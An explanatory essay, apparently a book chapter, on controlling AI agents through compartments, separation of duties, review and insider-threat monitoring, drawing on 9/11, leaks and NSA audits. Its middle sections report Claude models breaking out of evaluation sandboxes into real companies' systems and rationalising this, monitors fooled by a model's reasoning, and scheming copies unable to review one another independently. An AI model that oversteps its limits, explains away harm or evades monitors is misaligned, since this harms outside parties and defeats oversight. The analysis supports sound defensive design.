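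In late 1999, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, analysed messages linked to men known only as Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. Officials suspected that "something nefarious might be afoot". According to the 9/11 Commission, the NSA could quickly have learned from its own database that Nawaf might be Nawaf al Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid. But the NSA thought its job was to answer other agencies' requests, and no one asked it to identify him. With the full name, the State Department could have found that Hazmi had received a US visa in the same city as Khalid al Mihdhar, on almost the same day. The two men, who later took part in the 11 September attacks, flew to Los Angeles in January 2000 and entered the country unnoticed. In March, officials in Bangkok reported Hazmi's flight, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this to the FBI.

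The Commission did not think that putting the two men on a watchlist would by itself have prevented the attacks, since al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. Secrecy rules were also not the only reason the connections were missed, because the CIA either overlooked the report from Bangkok or missed its significance. The case therefore can't be used to measure how much need-to-know rules hinder work in general, and the Commission was writing after the attacks, when the missed connections were easier to see. Still, the case illustrates a kind of harm that would not appear in a log of refused requests.

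The same thing could happen at the retailer. An agent investigating failed card payments in Germany may not know that an agent in another compartment traced the same fault last week. It sends no request, receives no refusal, and spends the day repeating the work.

Incentives made the agencies' problem worse. Officials risked criminal, civil or administrative penalties for sharing too much but none for sharing too little, and no one had to bear the long-term consequences of excessive secrecy. Similarly, a manager who decides on requests between an organisation's compartments gets the blame if a secret leaks after an approval, while another team has to deal with the consequences of a refusal.

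The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to separate each report's content from the sources and methods behind it, and to circulate the content as widely as possible. Readers could request more detail, subject to rules about who could receive it, and an audit trail would record who looked. Congress responded in 2004 with a law that created a director of national intelligence and, according to the Center for Public Integrity, required what became known as the Information Sharing Environment. A comparable arrangement for agents would be a shared index of short summaries, such as "card payments failing since Tuesday, cause found", with customer data left out.

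Later leaks showed the risks of sharing information too widely. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables from embassies around the world. Very few related to Manning's work, but they were available on a widely shared military network, partly because of the push for sharing after 2001. Edward Snowden took a large collection of documents from the NSA in 2013. A decade later, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. Teixeira maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit, a job that required access to the systems but did not require reading their contents. An AI agent that maintains servers has similar access.

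The lessons of the September 2001 attacks and of the Manning and Snowden leaks conflict less than they seem to. The people who might have connected the clues before the attacks needed a few particular facts, whereas Manning and Snowden copied documents in bulk. An organisation can therefore let agents look up individual pieces of information that nobody expected them to need, while limiting how much each agent can open in a day. The limit has to be automatic, because an agent can read thousands of documents before anyone looks at the audit trail.

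### A missing boundary at Anthropic

All of this presumes that the boundaries exist. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of its own did not.

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack before it releases them. In a typical exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve a secret piece of text from a target machine. Because the tests are meant to measure capability, models take them without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Safety therefore depends heavily on isolating the exercise from the outside world.

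Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what happened when test environments were not isolated from the internet as intended. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the exercises, had left the connection open without either company knowing. Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The most serious impact came from Claude Opus 4.7, which gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

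Anthropic found the gap by reviewing its records, not through an alarm. It began the review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next. The review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which had reached the organisations' systems. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

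This first search relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit evaluator that has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the set contained one more incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

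Harmful runs were so rare that spot checks were unlikely to find them. If Anthropic had read a random 1 percent of the 141,006 runs, it would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six harmful ones. Testing the sandbox's boundary is much easier, since anyone can try to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox before the exercise starts.

#### How the models responded

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

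Claude Mythos 5 was the most concerning. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran it from points in the original transcript and added clues that the environment was real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, but continued in most reruns.

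Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with one another, tried to hide their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of scheming, but stronger evidence that a model with an ordinary assignment may go through an open boundary and keep going. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks designed to tempt models across a boundary, Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised escape in 59 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's automated auditor ran these simulations to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to how often it happens in normal use.

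The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* interprets the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. This explains why the boundary was missing in all four cases, since the same supplier built all the exercises, but not why the models reacted so differently once they were outside. Anthropic attributes the incidents to failures in both the environment and the models' alignment.

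A second safeguard might not have helped with Mythos 5. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems on the transcript, the system flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. Anthropic's newer monitors, which are built to detect sandbox escapes and can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

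#### What changed

Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default and to verify the isolation before each evaluation. Testers should first have the model try to escape under close human supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. They should also check that the exercise is solvable, because an agent facing an impossible task often looks for a way around it. A monitor should end any run that leaves the permitted scope.

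The guidance also changes the wording of prompts from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet". The new wording is an instruction, so it still applies if the boundary fails. The old wording described the environment, and when that description turned out to be false, it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

These precautions delayed work at Anthropic, which paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. That spring, it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. During that effort, it set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. But Anthropic acknowledges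 that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

Milder problems became public in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on what it could retrieve. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and the known cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for internal evaluations. This removes the risk but makes the evaluations less realistic, since a model that will browse the web after release is now tested without web access.

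An untested boundary may not work, and the risk that at least one has failed grows with the number of boundaries. If each of the twenty compartments in the invented example has a 1 percent chance of being open by accident, the chance that at least one is open is about 18 percent, and the $1 million limit on losses doesn't hold for a project whose compartment is open. The company can test most of this automatically every night. A script inside each sandbox can try to contact an outside server that the company owns, and another can use one project's credential to request a harmless file from another project. To test memory, staff can put a made-up word in one project's notes and see whether an agent on another project can find it. Every attempt should fail, and if one succeeds, the company should stop the agents in that compartment until the gap is closed.

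## Separation of duties: requiring a second party

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive operation so that no single party can complete it alone. The retailer's agent could add a line to the checkout code that copies card numbers. Neither narrower permissions nor a well-tested compartment would stop it, since changing that code is its job and the shop eventually runs the result. But the retailer can refuse to run new code until somebody else has approved it.

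Saltzer and Schroeder included a version of separation of duties among their design principles in 1975. They credited it to Roger Needham, who had observed in 1973 that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. Different people can hold the keys, so a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to open the lock.

### Payments, code and nuclear weapons

An employee who can add a supplier to the books, approve its invoices and release the money can invent a supplier and pay it. Companies give these tasks to different people so that the fraud requires an accomplice or a colleague who doesn't look closely.

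Accomplices are common in detected frauds. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Two or more people took part in 49 percent of them. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. ACFE thinks this is partly because groups can get around controls more easily. That is plausible, but groups may also form where there is more money to take, and the survey excludes frauds that a second signature prevented. Many of the accomplices worked outside the company. A dishonest supplier, for example, can send a false invoice but cannot approve it.

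Software companies apply the principle to code. A programmer submits a proposed change, usually called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it into the shared code. Reviewers mostly look for bugs, but the rule also means a dishonest programmer has to get harmful code past someone else.

The strictest version protects nuclear weapons. The US Air Force's *Safety Rules for Long Term Storage and Maintenance Operations for Nuclear Weapons* (2024) require at least two authorised people to be present during any operation involving one, unless a specific rule makes an exception. The equipment in American missile silos also enforces this, because crews must turn two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both in time, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

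The US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) sets demanding standards for a second person. Both members of a team must be certified as reliable, know the safety requirements of the task, be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, and step in at once to stop it. Personnel must report a violation if someone was alone with an opportunity to tamper, even if there is no sign of tampering. By this standard, an employee who approves a command they cannot read would not count as a second person. These standards are practical for the Air Force because few people handle nuclear weapons and they follow fixed procedures, whereas a coding agent may take hundreds of different actions in a day.

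### Clark and Wilson's rules

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned commercial practice into rules for computer systems. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, they argued that military security mainly aimed to prevent disclosure, while businesses worried more about fraud and error, both of which involve improper changes to data.

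In their model, users can change important data only by running approved programs, and the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. For a purchase, the list might look like this:

| User | Program | Data the program may change |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Place an order | Orders |
| Warehouse clerk | Record a delivery | Stock |
| Accounts clerk | Enter an invoice | Invoices |
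| Finance manager | Release a payment | Cash account |

The payment program compares the order, the delivery and the invoice before releasing money. A buyer who invents an order cannot trigger a payment without a delivery record, which only the warehouse clerk can create.

The computer enforces whatever list it is given, even one that gives the buyer all four entries. Clark and Wilson therefore required people to certify that the list keeps duties apart. Anyone who certifies a program or changes its entries on the list may not run that program. Each program must also log enough information for an auditor to reconstruct what happened, and users can add to this log but not rewrite it.

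Clark and Wilson knew that employees could still conspire. They suggested choosing the participants in an operation at random, so that a conspirator could not count on having an accomplice in the right place.

The list works equally well if one of the users is an AI agent. The checks inside the programs are harder to apply to an agent's code. A payment program can verify that three records match, but no comparable test establishes that a piece of code is harmless. Clark and Wilson required programs to convert unchecked input into valid data or reject it, and code written by an agent is unchecked input that is hard to validate. Automated tests can confirm that the checkout page adds up prices correctly, but somebody still has to judge whether the code does anything else.

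### From proposal to record

For the retailer's checkout repair, the division could work as follows.

1. The agent submits two changed files and asks for their release. It has no credential for the live servers.
2. A reviewer reads the files and approves them. A conventional program then computes a digest of the files, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character, and attaches it to the approval.
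3. A release program, which alone holds the credential for the live servers, computes the digest again. If it matches an unused approval, the program publishes the files and marks the approval as used.
4. Each step adds an entry to a log on a separate machine. The agent, the reviewer and the release program can add entries but cannot change or delete any.

The digest ensures that the reviewer has approved exactly the files that go live. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a system with four similar roles: a planner, a gate that applies the policy, an executor and an auditor. Jing's first version checked only the description of the approved action, so an agent could get approval for one file and then replace it with another. A later version let an agent use the same approval twice, so an agent approved to transfer $5,000 could transfer it two times.

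The log can fail as well. When eight processes wrote to Jing's log at once, about 31 percent of the entries disappeared. An auditor relying on the log would have wrongly concluded that the unrecorded actions never happened. A lock that made the processes take turns stopped the losses.

In Jing's benchmark, combining this arrangement with a sandbox reduced the share of dangerous actions carried out from 98.3 percent to 7.7 percent, while 11.1 percent of legitimate tasks were refused.

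The arrangement also needs a rule about who counts as a different party. An employee cannot normally create a second employee to approve their expenses, but an agent that can start other agents could ask one of them for approval, and the log would show two names. The retailer therefore has to keep the agent from choosing its reviewer, writing the reviewer's instructions or changing the list of approvers, though the reviewer may still be another copy of the same model.

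### The value of an independent reviewer

Let *p* be the chance that the party proposing an action is hostile, and assume that a hostile proposer attempts a harmful action. Let *q* be the chance that the reviewer is hostile, given that the proposer is. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that an honest reviewer catches.

A harmful action can get through in two ways. The reviewer may be hostile and approve it deliberately, which has probability *q*. Or the reviewer may be honest and miss it, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*). The total chance that a hostile action gets through is therefore

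*p*[*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)]

The table uses invented numbers, with *p* = 0.001 throughout.

| Reviewer | *q* | *c* | Chance that a hostile action gets through | Risk removed by review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.001 | 0% |
| Independent of the proposer | 0.001 | 0.8 | about 0.0002 | 80% |
| Probably hostile if the proposer is | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 0.0009 | 8% |

Both reviewers catch the same share of harmful actions when they are honest, so the difference between them comes entirely from *q*. In general, review removes a share (1 − *q*)*c* of the risk. If *q* is 0.9, even a reviewer who catches every harmful action when honest removes only 10 percent of the risk.

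Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* compares employees who secretly work for someone else with scheming models. Spies are very unlikely to make up even 10 percent of a company's employees, so a randomly chosen colleague who reviews a spy's work is probably honest. But a model that is scheming in one setting may well be scheming in others, so a second instance of it may not be an independent reviewer. Redwood Research concludes that a company cannot get a high chance of catching harmful actions just by having instances of an untrusted model check one another.

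An employee may turn against a company because of debts, a grievance or a foreign recruiter, and most colleagues will not share that history. A model's aims, by contrast, come largely from training, which all its copies share. Any one copy may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, but if the copy that wrote the code is hostile, the copy that reviews it probably is too.

Adding more copies helps very little. Suppose that the copies are either all hostile or all honest, that *q* is still 0.9, and that honest copies make independent mistakes. Three copies would catch 99.2 percent of harmful actions if honest, but would remove only about 10 percent of the risk. Three independent people with the same skill would remove about 99 percent.

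The value of 0.9 is a guess. A copy can be much more useful against causes of harm other than a hostile model. If a stranger's bug report has taken over one instance, a second instance may notice the strange result, as long as it has not read the same report. A fresh copy may also catch an ordinary mistake, although it is likely to share some of the first copy's weaknesses. A company that uses copies as reviewers should still count on very little protection against a hostile model.

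### A reviewer from another developer

Nadella's rule that no model should verify its own work suggests using a different model to check it. The independence of the two models can be partly tested, and several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike if the models come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Errors were also more alike among more accurate models. This suggests that models bought from two different companies may become less independent as they improve.

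In code and text review, using a different model for the second review seems to help moderately. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) measured the overlap between two reviews, meaning the share of all reported defects that appeared in both. The overlap was 52.2 percent for two reviews by the same model and between 37 and 46 percent for reviews by different models. A different model therefore adds more new findings, but two reviews by the same model also differ on nearly half of the defects.

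Defects that neither model reports are more worrying. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested 15 models from five families on the same factual claims. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated, but there were still cases where both models accepted a false claim and rejected the true one, so their agreement looked like confirmation.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer also needs a specification to check the code against. Without one, even a model from another company can only compare code with code, and can't tell whether the code does what people wanted. The retailer could specify that the checkout page may send card numbers only to its payment processor. A line that sends them elsewhere then breaks a stated rule, and a reviewer doesn't have to guess whether an engineer asked for it.

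These studies concern honest errors, so they help estimate *c* but provide little evidence about *q*. A separately trained model should be less likely to share a hostile model's aims, but developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, and cheating can spread between agents that work together. Nobody has measured *q* for two leading models. A deployer can reasonably prefer a reviewer from another developer without assuming it is as independent as a human colleague.

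### The reviewer's time

People are the obvious alternative, because an employee is very unlikely to collude with the model. But people review work more slowly than agents produce it.

Delay rises sharply as a reviewer approaches full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and requests arriving at random, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(*m* − *a*) hours, where *m* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle per hour and *a* is the number that arrive. Suppose a reviewer can handle four an hour. With three arriving, the average request takes one hour. With 3.8 arriving, it takes five hours, so about a quarter more work has multiplied the delay by five. If more than four arrive, the backlog grows without limit. (These figures are invented, and real teams can reassign people when a queue gets long.)

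Data from open-source projects show a similar rise in delay. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The median time from when a request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in their earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in their later ones. A growing backlog could explain this, although changes in when agents submitted work could also have contributed.

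AI-generated code also seems to need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If every round takes equally long, a review that takes an hour for human-written code would take about 67 minutes for AI-generated code.

Waiting for approval costs more when a repair is urgent. If the checkout page fails at three in the morning, the retailer may lose sales until an approver wakes up. The Air Force allows deviations from many of its nuclear safety rules in an emergency, but never the use of a weapon without a valid, authenticated order. The retailer could similarly let the agent restore the last approved version of the page without a second party, while still requiring approval for new code. The page might lose a recent feature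 overnight, but the agent could not use the emergency to release unreviewed code.

Many projects save time by skipping independent review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84 percent of pull requests written by agents in a sample of popular GitHub projects had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment, so the true share that no human inspected is probably lower.

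*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written ones was 21.5 percent. That developer is a second party in relation to the agent, but one careless or dishonest person is then enough to let something harmful through, whereas it takes two when a colleague reviews code that a person wrote. A dishonest developer could ask the agent for harmful code and approve it, and a rushed one has an incentive to accept any change that finishes the task.

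Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written code can appear to receive more independent review than human-written code if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but receives less if that developer counts as the author.

### Approvals that nobody can judge

A reviewer also has to understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. The prompts showed the command the agent wanted to run but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

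Plain language solves only part of the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

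The people with standing rules chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases and then approved much of what the agent proposed. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked fewer excessive actions than the group that reviewed everything, so fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. Some participants may have welcomed the extra actions. An approval shows what a person accepted at that moment, which may differ from what they had authorised beforehand.

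The people who set those rules were deciding for themselves. In a company, the approver may be protecting customers or colleagues who never see the prompt, so it is a larger problem if the approver is willing to go along with the agent.

### Approval by habit

People who receive many harmless requests learn to expect the next one to be harmless. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue or a deadline more than growing trust.

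According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. The high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, since most prompts probably concern safe commands. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission prompts switched off.

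To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

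The testers were working in an artificial environment with none of their own files at stake, so employees protecting a live system might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were openly dangerous, whereas a hostile agent would try to make its request look ordinary. Anthropic also sells the product with the automated check and benefits if customers accept fewer prompts.

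The results can still be put into the formula for review. With *q* = 0.001, an honest reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of harmful actions removes about 13.6 percent of the risk. One who catches 5 percent removes about 5 percent, less than the 8 percent from the probably hostile copy in the invented example, so a reviewer's independence helps little if the reviewer has stopped reading.

Requiring approval from both the tester and the automated check would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone, 943 instead of 937. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check allowed. Six is a small number, but the shortfall suggests that the same commands were hard for both. The 89 percent is also a measure of *c*. Anthropic supplies both the agent and the check, and the experiment did not test whether the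 check would stay reliable against a hostile agent.

Evidence from ordinary code review is less clear. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved 30.1 percent of agents' pull requests in their earlier work and 36.8 percent in their later work. These rates are much lower than 97 percent partly because many reviews only leave comments. Comments on particular lines fell by 22 percent between the first and last tenth of reviewers' reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. But the researchers did not measure code quality directly, and if the agents improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable.

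Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agent-written changes that developers merged without human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. This seems to conflict with the other study's finding, but both trends could be real, since a project can start reviewing every change while its reviewers spend less effort on each. Neither study measured how many harmful changes the reviewers caught.

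### Spending attention where it counts

The difference between prompts and plans suggests that reviewers would be more useful checking plans. People may reject plans more often simply because plans are more likely to need changes, but plans are also easier to judge. An engineer can tell that "move the customer database to a new server" is a bad idea more easily than they can interpret the commands that would do it.

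However, approving a plan gives weaker control than approving an exact action, because the agent may depart from the plan or carry it out in a harmful way. The retailer can reduce this problem by having a conventional program check each action against limits in the approved plan, and by having a person approve the finished code before release. Routine commands inside a sealed test environment then need no human approval, because the agent's permissions and the environment's isolation already limit what they can do. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

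Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and giving a second look to long runs of approvals by one person. Rotation also prevents a dishonest developer from arranging for a friendly reviewer, an advantage Clark and Wilson saw in random selection. The retailer could also measure its own *c* by occasionally placing a harmless imitation of a dangerous change in the queue and setting the release program to reject it whatever the reviewer decides.

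An engineer who has two hours a day for review can spend 36 seconds on each of 200 commands or 15 minutes on each of eight releases. Fifteen minutes may be enough to ask why a fix to the card form needs to contact an unfamiliar server.

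## Monitoring and investigation: the record of insider-threat programs

A reviewer who approves releases sees only the actions that need approval. The retailer's agent also reads files, runs queries and sends messages within its permissions, and nobody approves those actions. Employers have the same problem with people, since most of an employee's work needs no second person's approval, so they watch for signs of trouble and investigate the ones that look serious. Governments have done this for decades, and their record gives some idea of what a company can expect if it monitors its agents the same way.

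### From vetting to response

Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into those an organisation applies before it trusts someone and those it applies afterwards. The first kind is vetting, in which the employer confirms the applicant's identity, looks for a criminal record, checks their education and work history, and may look for large debts or links to hostile groups. But most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it, and vetting can't detect motives that form later, so most of a program consists of continuing observation.

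An executive order signed by President Obama requires US government agencies with access to classified information to run an insider-threat program that meets 26 minimum standards. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains what this involves. Suppose a system administrator at one of these agencies copies 4,000 files to a removable drive at two in the morning.

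Software on the agency's classified computers can record keystrokes, capture the screen, and copy emails, chats and files. Analysts write rules, called triggers, that raise an alert when someone does something unusual, such as copying thousands of files at night. The administrator has signed an agreement acknowledging the monitoring.

The alert goes to a central office, usually called a hub, which also has access to records from elsewhere in the agency. These can include building entries, foreign travel, financial disclosures and disciplinary files. The task force's list of useful personnel records also includes mental health records, discrimination complaints and court-ordered deductions from pay.

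An analyst first looks for an innocent explanation. The analyst can close the alert if, for example, the personnel file shows that the administrator's new job is to move an archive to another building. If nothing explains the copying, the hub opens a preliminary inquiry and may then refer the matter to the FBI. Lesser matters go to the agency's security, personnel or employee-assistance staff. Whoever takes the case should report the outcome to the hub so that analysts can improve the triggers. Investigators must also preserve evidence for a possible prosecution and avoid helping a manager retaliate against a lawful whistleblower.

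The people who run the monitoring need watching too. The task force advises hubs to hide the details of their triggers from the agency's computer staff, who install the software and have the widest access. Some programs have supervisors, colleagues or outsiders review what the analysts look at.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives private companies similar advice in a guide it updated in September 2026. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), CISA recommends a governance group drawn from physical security, personnel, computing, legal and privacy teams, because each may have different information about the same case. It also advises that when a company dismisses someone, it should cut off their access according to the risk, recover their equipment and escort them on any later visit. The American Public Power Association reported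 that CISA's earlier guide also said a program should help individuals rather than try to catch them out.

The task force has assessed how more than 97 departments and agencies are implementing the minimum standards. An agency can pass by having a hub, signed agreements and the right software. Passing doesn't show how many disloyal insiders the program catches or deters.

### Why success is hard to measure

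Martin and Mercer write that many practices in personnel security have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence", and that practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs that someone will become a threat. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research, is a little more positive, reporting better understanding and some reduction of certain threats, but also significant gaps.

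Part of the difficulty is that capable insiders try not to be found, so an agency that catches eight cannot tell whether there were nine or eighty. If its program improves and catches twelve the next year, the agency may appear to have become less secure. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations underestimate insider activity because they treat a lack of evidence for it as evidence that there is none.

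Serious cases are also rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency can expect one major betrayal every five years and that a new program halves the risk. The chance of five years without a betrayal is about 37 percent without the program and 61 percent with it. So even if the program were useless, the agency would have a better than one in three chance of going five years without a betrayal, and its managers might well credit the program.

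A controlled trial would help show whether monitoring works, but an agency that has just lost secrets is unlikely to leave some staff unmonitored as a control group. Researchers have instead studied single techniques, audited reforms and examined past failures.

### Screening employees with the polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed whether research supports using polygraphs to screen government employees.

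The committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, usually mock crimes. In these, an examiner could ask a precise question, such as whether the person took a particular file. Only four of the studies also simulated screening, where questions are vaguer and an honest person may not be sure of the right answer. Most of the relevant studies were below the quality that US science agencies normally require for funding. The committee concluded that polygraphs can distinguish lies from truth in specific incidents "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", and that they are almost certainly less accurate in screening.

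It then worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if one liar and one truthful person take the test, the liar gets the more suspicious result 90 percent of the time. That is more accurate than the committee thought polygraphs could be in practice. The agency can still choose how suspicious a result has to be before someone fails.

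| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The strict setting puts about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for every spy it identifies, while the lenient one misses most spies. If the agency gave the strict test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, about 83 percent of those who failed would be guilty. The only difference is the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty. In the committee's calculations, the base rate affected the ratio of false to true accusations far more than the test's accuracy or strictness did.

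Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test for the patients who screen positive. The polygraph has no such follow-up, so the committee advised agencies to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The committee also worried that agencies would lose good employees through false suspicion and would relax other precautions because they trusted the test.

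The committee did think polygraphs might deter spies and prompt admissions. These benefits depend on people believing the test works, which they may do even if it is inaccurate. Congress told the Department of Energy to revamp its screening program in light of the report. Six years after the report appeared, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed both expansion and abolition among the options.

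### The NSA after Snowden

According to government auditors, Snowden, an NSA contractor, took about 1.5 million documents from the agency between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013 the NSA began 40 reforms called "Secure-the-Net". Two years later it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) checked the seven of the 40 Secure-the-Net initiatives that concerned privileged access, the wider access that administrators need to run computer systems. Auditors visited four sites, read policies and logs, interviewed users and tested some of the controls.

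| Reform | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Create a new model for system administration, with levels of access | Implemented |
| Count the system administrators and remove access they do not need | Implemented |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented |
| Require two-stage authentication for system administration | Partly implemented |
| Use technology to oversee what privileged users do | Not effectively implemented |
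| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not effectively implemented |

At three of the four sites, the auditors saw unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside rooms that the two-person rule was supposed to protect.

The NSA's attempts to reduce access went worst. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many privileged users it had, and it no longer had the spreadsheet it used to count them. It removed privileged access from some users and made them apply again, which gave it a baseline, but the number of privileged users then kept rising. The list of people who could use removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The NSA made everyone reapply, compared the number of requests with an earlier estimate that it could not document, and reported a reduction.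 The number of people allowed to use removable media also rose over the following year.

The NSA answered that it had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that it could never eliminate insider risk. It called its progress "a good news story". The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General accepted that the situation had been urgent but thought the agency still needed a strategy and a way to measure completion. NSA staff had written some internal reports on the reforms only after declaring the reforms complete. When the audit became public, FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the agency still lacked some protections meant to prevent another such leak.

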